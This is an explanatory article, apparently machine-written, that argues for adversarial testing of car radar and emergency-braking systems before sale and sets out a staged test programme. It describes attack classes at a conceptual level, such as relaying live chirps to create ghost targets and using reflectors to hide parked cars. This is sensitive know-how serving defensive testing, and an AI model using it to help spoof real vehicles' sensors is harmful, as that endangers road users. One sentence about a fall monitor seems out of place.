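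Random trials can put an upper limit on the average failure rate in ordinary driving, but a search for attacks can only put a lower limit on the maximum failure rate under attack. If the best attack found works in 20% of runs, an attacker can succeed at least that often, and a better attack may exist. Even a thorough search that finds no attack doesn't show that the maximum is zero.

Trials help measure the risk from a specific attack. If a car withstands one set of reflectors in 300 independent runs, that attack works less than about 1% of the time under the tested conditions. The result doesn't cover other sets of reflectors, which an attacker could use instead.

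### The case for attacking a radar before it goes on sale

An adversarial search looks for dangerous inputs that ordinary test drives contain only by chance. In the example above, it might find the roadside arrangement in a few hours, whereas random testing would need about 3,000 approaches for a 95% chance of encountering it. Finding it would also help drivers who never meet an attacker, because the same arrangement can occur by accident.

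Engineers may be able to change less if the test comes late. Carmakers make engineering and marketing decisions "years in advance of vehicle sales", according to the NHTSA notice quoted by Land Line in November 2026. A defence that varies chirp timing may need hardware that can produce and process those chirps, so a software update might not be able to add it later. Since many cars share one design, a weakness found after sale could affect all of them.

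Research papers cannot replace a manufacturer's own tests. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies in their survey attacked only one sensor, and that short-term evaluation was a common limitation. They also demonstrated an attack on two sensors, but only in a digital simulation. A manufacturer can test the combination of radar, camera, software and brakes that it intends to sell.

### Four objections

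#### The attackers are unrealistic

Many published attacks assume access to the network or its input, and a successful attack on one component may never affect braking. A manufacturer that redesigns a radar to resist an attack nobody could carry out may waste money or make ordinary detection worse.

This is a good reason to define the attacker before testing and to measure the vehicle's behaviour. It is a weaker reason not to test at all, because researchers have already transmitted convincing echoes outdoors and hidden vehicles with reflectors. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the network is also useful in laboratory tests, even if a real attacker would lack it. If the function withstands this attacker, a less informed one with the same equipment should do no better. If it fails, further tests can show how much of the attack's success depends on that knowledge.

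Zhang and colleagues offer rules that can help decide which attacks to test first. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames rates no higher than "medium" for continuity, although tracking can raise the rating to "high". The rules are less suited to excluding attacks. They are based on a vehicle with separate stages for detection, tracking and planning, and the survey leaves out newer designs in which a single network turns sensor data into driving actions.

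#### It costs too much

One objection to testing radar against attackers is that it takes track time away from testing in rain, in darkness and with unusual vehicles. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) gives this objection some support, reporting that current systems have trouble at high speeds and in low light even without an attacker. A carmaker whose systems have these problems should put ordinary performance first.

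But much of the expense is shared, because both kinds of test use the same track, soft target vehicle, instruments and recordings. A digital search can also narrow thousands of possible attacks to a few worth testing physically. At five minutes per run, 300 runs for each of ten attacks would take 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. Using 60 runs per attack would reduce this to 50 hours, but even if no attack succeeded in any run, the results would only put an upper limit of about 5% on each attack's success rate.

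#### The variants never end

An attacker can change the position, strength, timing or shape of a signal in more ways than anyone can test. Testers can group these changes by whether they add a false object, hide a real one, or make a real one appear in the wrong place. Within each group, they search for the most harmful change that the attacker's equipment could produce.

The physical limits described earlier also make the search smaller than it would be for someone who could edit the data file. But the groups cover only the effects that testers have thought of. A new kind of switchable surface might produce an effect that fits none of the groups, so the programme has to add attacks as researchers discover them.

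#### A pass creates false confidence

This objection is probably the most serious. A team may fail to deceive a radar because the radar is robust, or because the team missed a condition the attack needs, as Kim and colleagues at first did with other sensors.

Testers can check that their attack works by first trying it on a version of the product with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, they have learned nothing about the defences. When a product passes, they should also report the attacker's knowledge, equipment and time, because no test can support a claim like "secure against spoofing". A useful claim would be "withstood ten attacks by a team with full design documents and six weeks".

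### A test programme for one emergency-braking function

For example, a car might use a camera and a radar to brake for a stationary vehicle in its lane. A neural network detects objects in the radar's range-Doppler map, a tracker follows them, and the fusion software decides whether to brake. If the car approaches at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it has to recognise the danger by the time it is about 16 metres from the vehicle.

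#### Stating the harm and the attacker

The programme starts with two failures to look for: the car hits the stationary vehicle, or it loses more than 10 km/h when nothing is there. At full braking, losing 10 km/h takes only about 0.35 seconds, or seven 50-millisecond measurement cycles. A check that cancels false braking after half a second would be too slow to prevent the second failure.

For this function, the manufacturer might choose two attackers to test against. One is a driver ahead who carries a device that returns the radar's live chirp and creates a nearer ghost target. The other attaches reflectors to a parked car to hide it from the radar. Both can buy the same model of car and practise on it. Another team tests against attackers who can write to the car's data links.

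#### Attacking the model digitally

Testers next alter recordings of real approaches, making only changes that the chosen device or reflectors could produce, and measure how the network and the fusion software respond. They then search for the positions and signals that delay braking the most or cause the longest false stop.

A general comparison like the one by Zhou and colleagues can help a carmaker choose a fusion design, but it does not search for the worst case. Here, the testers would focus on one vehicle in the lane and include the camera's response, because reflectors on a car also change its appearance.

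#### Sending signals into the real radar

Testers then try the most harmful candidates on a production radar running the software intended for sale. Test equipment feeds signals into the radar in a shielded room. This step includes effects that recordings may leave out, such as an overloaded receiver or a detection threshold that changes between frames.

Replaying stored signals is enough to test a radar that always sends the same chirps. If the radar varies them, it may reject an old recording and appear well protected, so the test equipment has to respond to the live chirp, as the attacker's device does.

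#### Testing over the air and measuring the braking

Only a few attacks need testing on a track. The track has to be closed and far enough from other traffic that its signals can't affect another driver's brakes, and the operators need permission to transmit. Testers replace the parked car with a soft target. They start at low speed, then vary the approach, the light and the surroundings. They also repeat each run without the attack, because the system may sometimes fail in the dark even when it isn't being attacked.

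They record the network's accuracy in each frame, but judge the function by when it brakes and how fast the car is travelling at impact. Seven missed frames spread over an approach may have no effect. Seven in a row give the same frame accuracy, but if they come at the last moment when braking could prevent a collision, and the software waits for a new detection, the car starts braking 0.35 seconds late. It travels almost 5 metres in that time and hits the vehicle at about 32 km/h.

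For false braking, testers also record how long the car keeps braking and whether the driver can override it. A fall monitor that labels frames correctly is no help if its alarm never reaches the carer, so the equivalent measure would be whether the alarm arrives and how quickly.

#### Letting the attacker respond

If the carmaker adds a check that detects shifted chirps and the ghost attack stops working, the carmaker should give the testers the check's design and time to try to get past it. The testers should also try to set off the check's alarm, in case the car's response is dangerous.

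Likewise, if retraining makes the network detect the parked car again, testers need to search for a new arrangement of reflectors that hides the car from the retrained network. Repeating the old arrangement would show only that the network has learned to handle that example.

If the carmaker tests ten attacks and calculates a separate 95% confidence limit for each, the chance that all ten limits are correct is only about 60%, assuming the tests are independent. To have 95% confidence in all ten while keeping each limit at 1%, it needs about 530 runs without a failure per attack instead of 300. It could reasonably accept a higher limit for an attack that requires expensive equipment and a prepared site.

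#### Repeating the tests after updates

Any update to the network, the chirps, the detection threshold or the fusion software can change the test results. The testers can keep a standard set of successful attacks and run them digitally after every update. They can then repeat the hardware and track tests if the digital results change or the update affects how the radar transmits. They also need to search for new attacks, because an update can remove one weakness and create another.

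A camera update needs the same treatment. If the new camera network produces fewer false vehicle detections, engineers may give its output more weight, which could make a radar ghost less likely to cause braking. But the car could also become more dependent on the camera at night, when the radar might be the only sensor to detect a parked vehicle.
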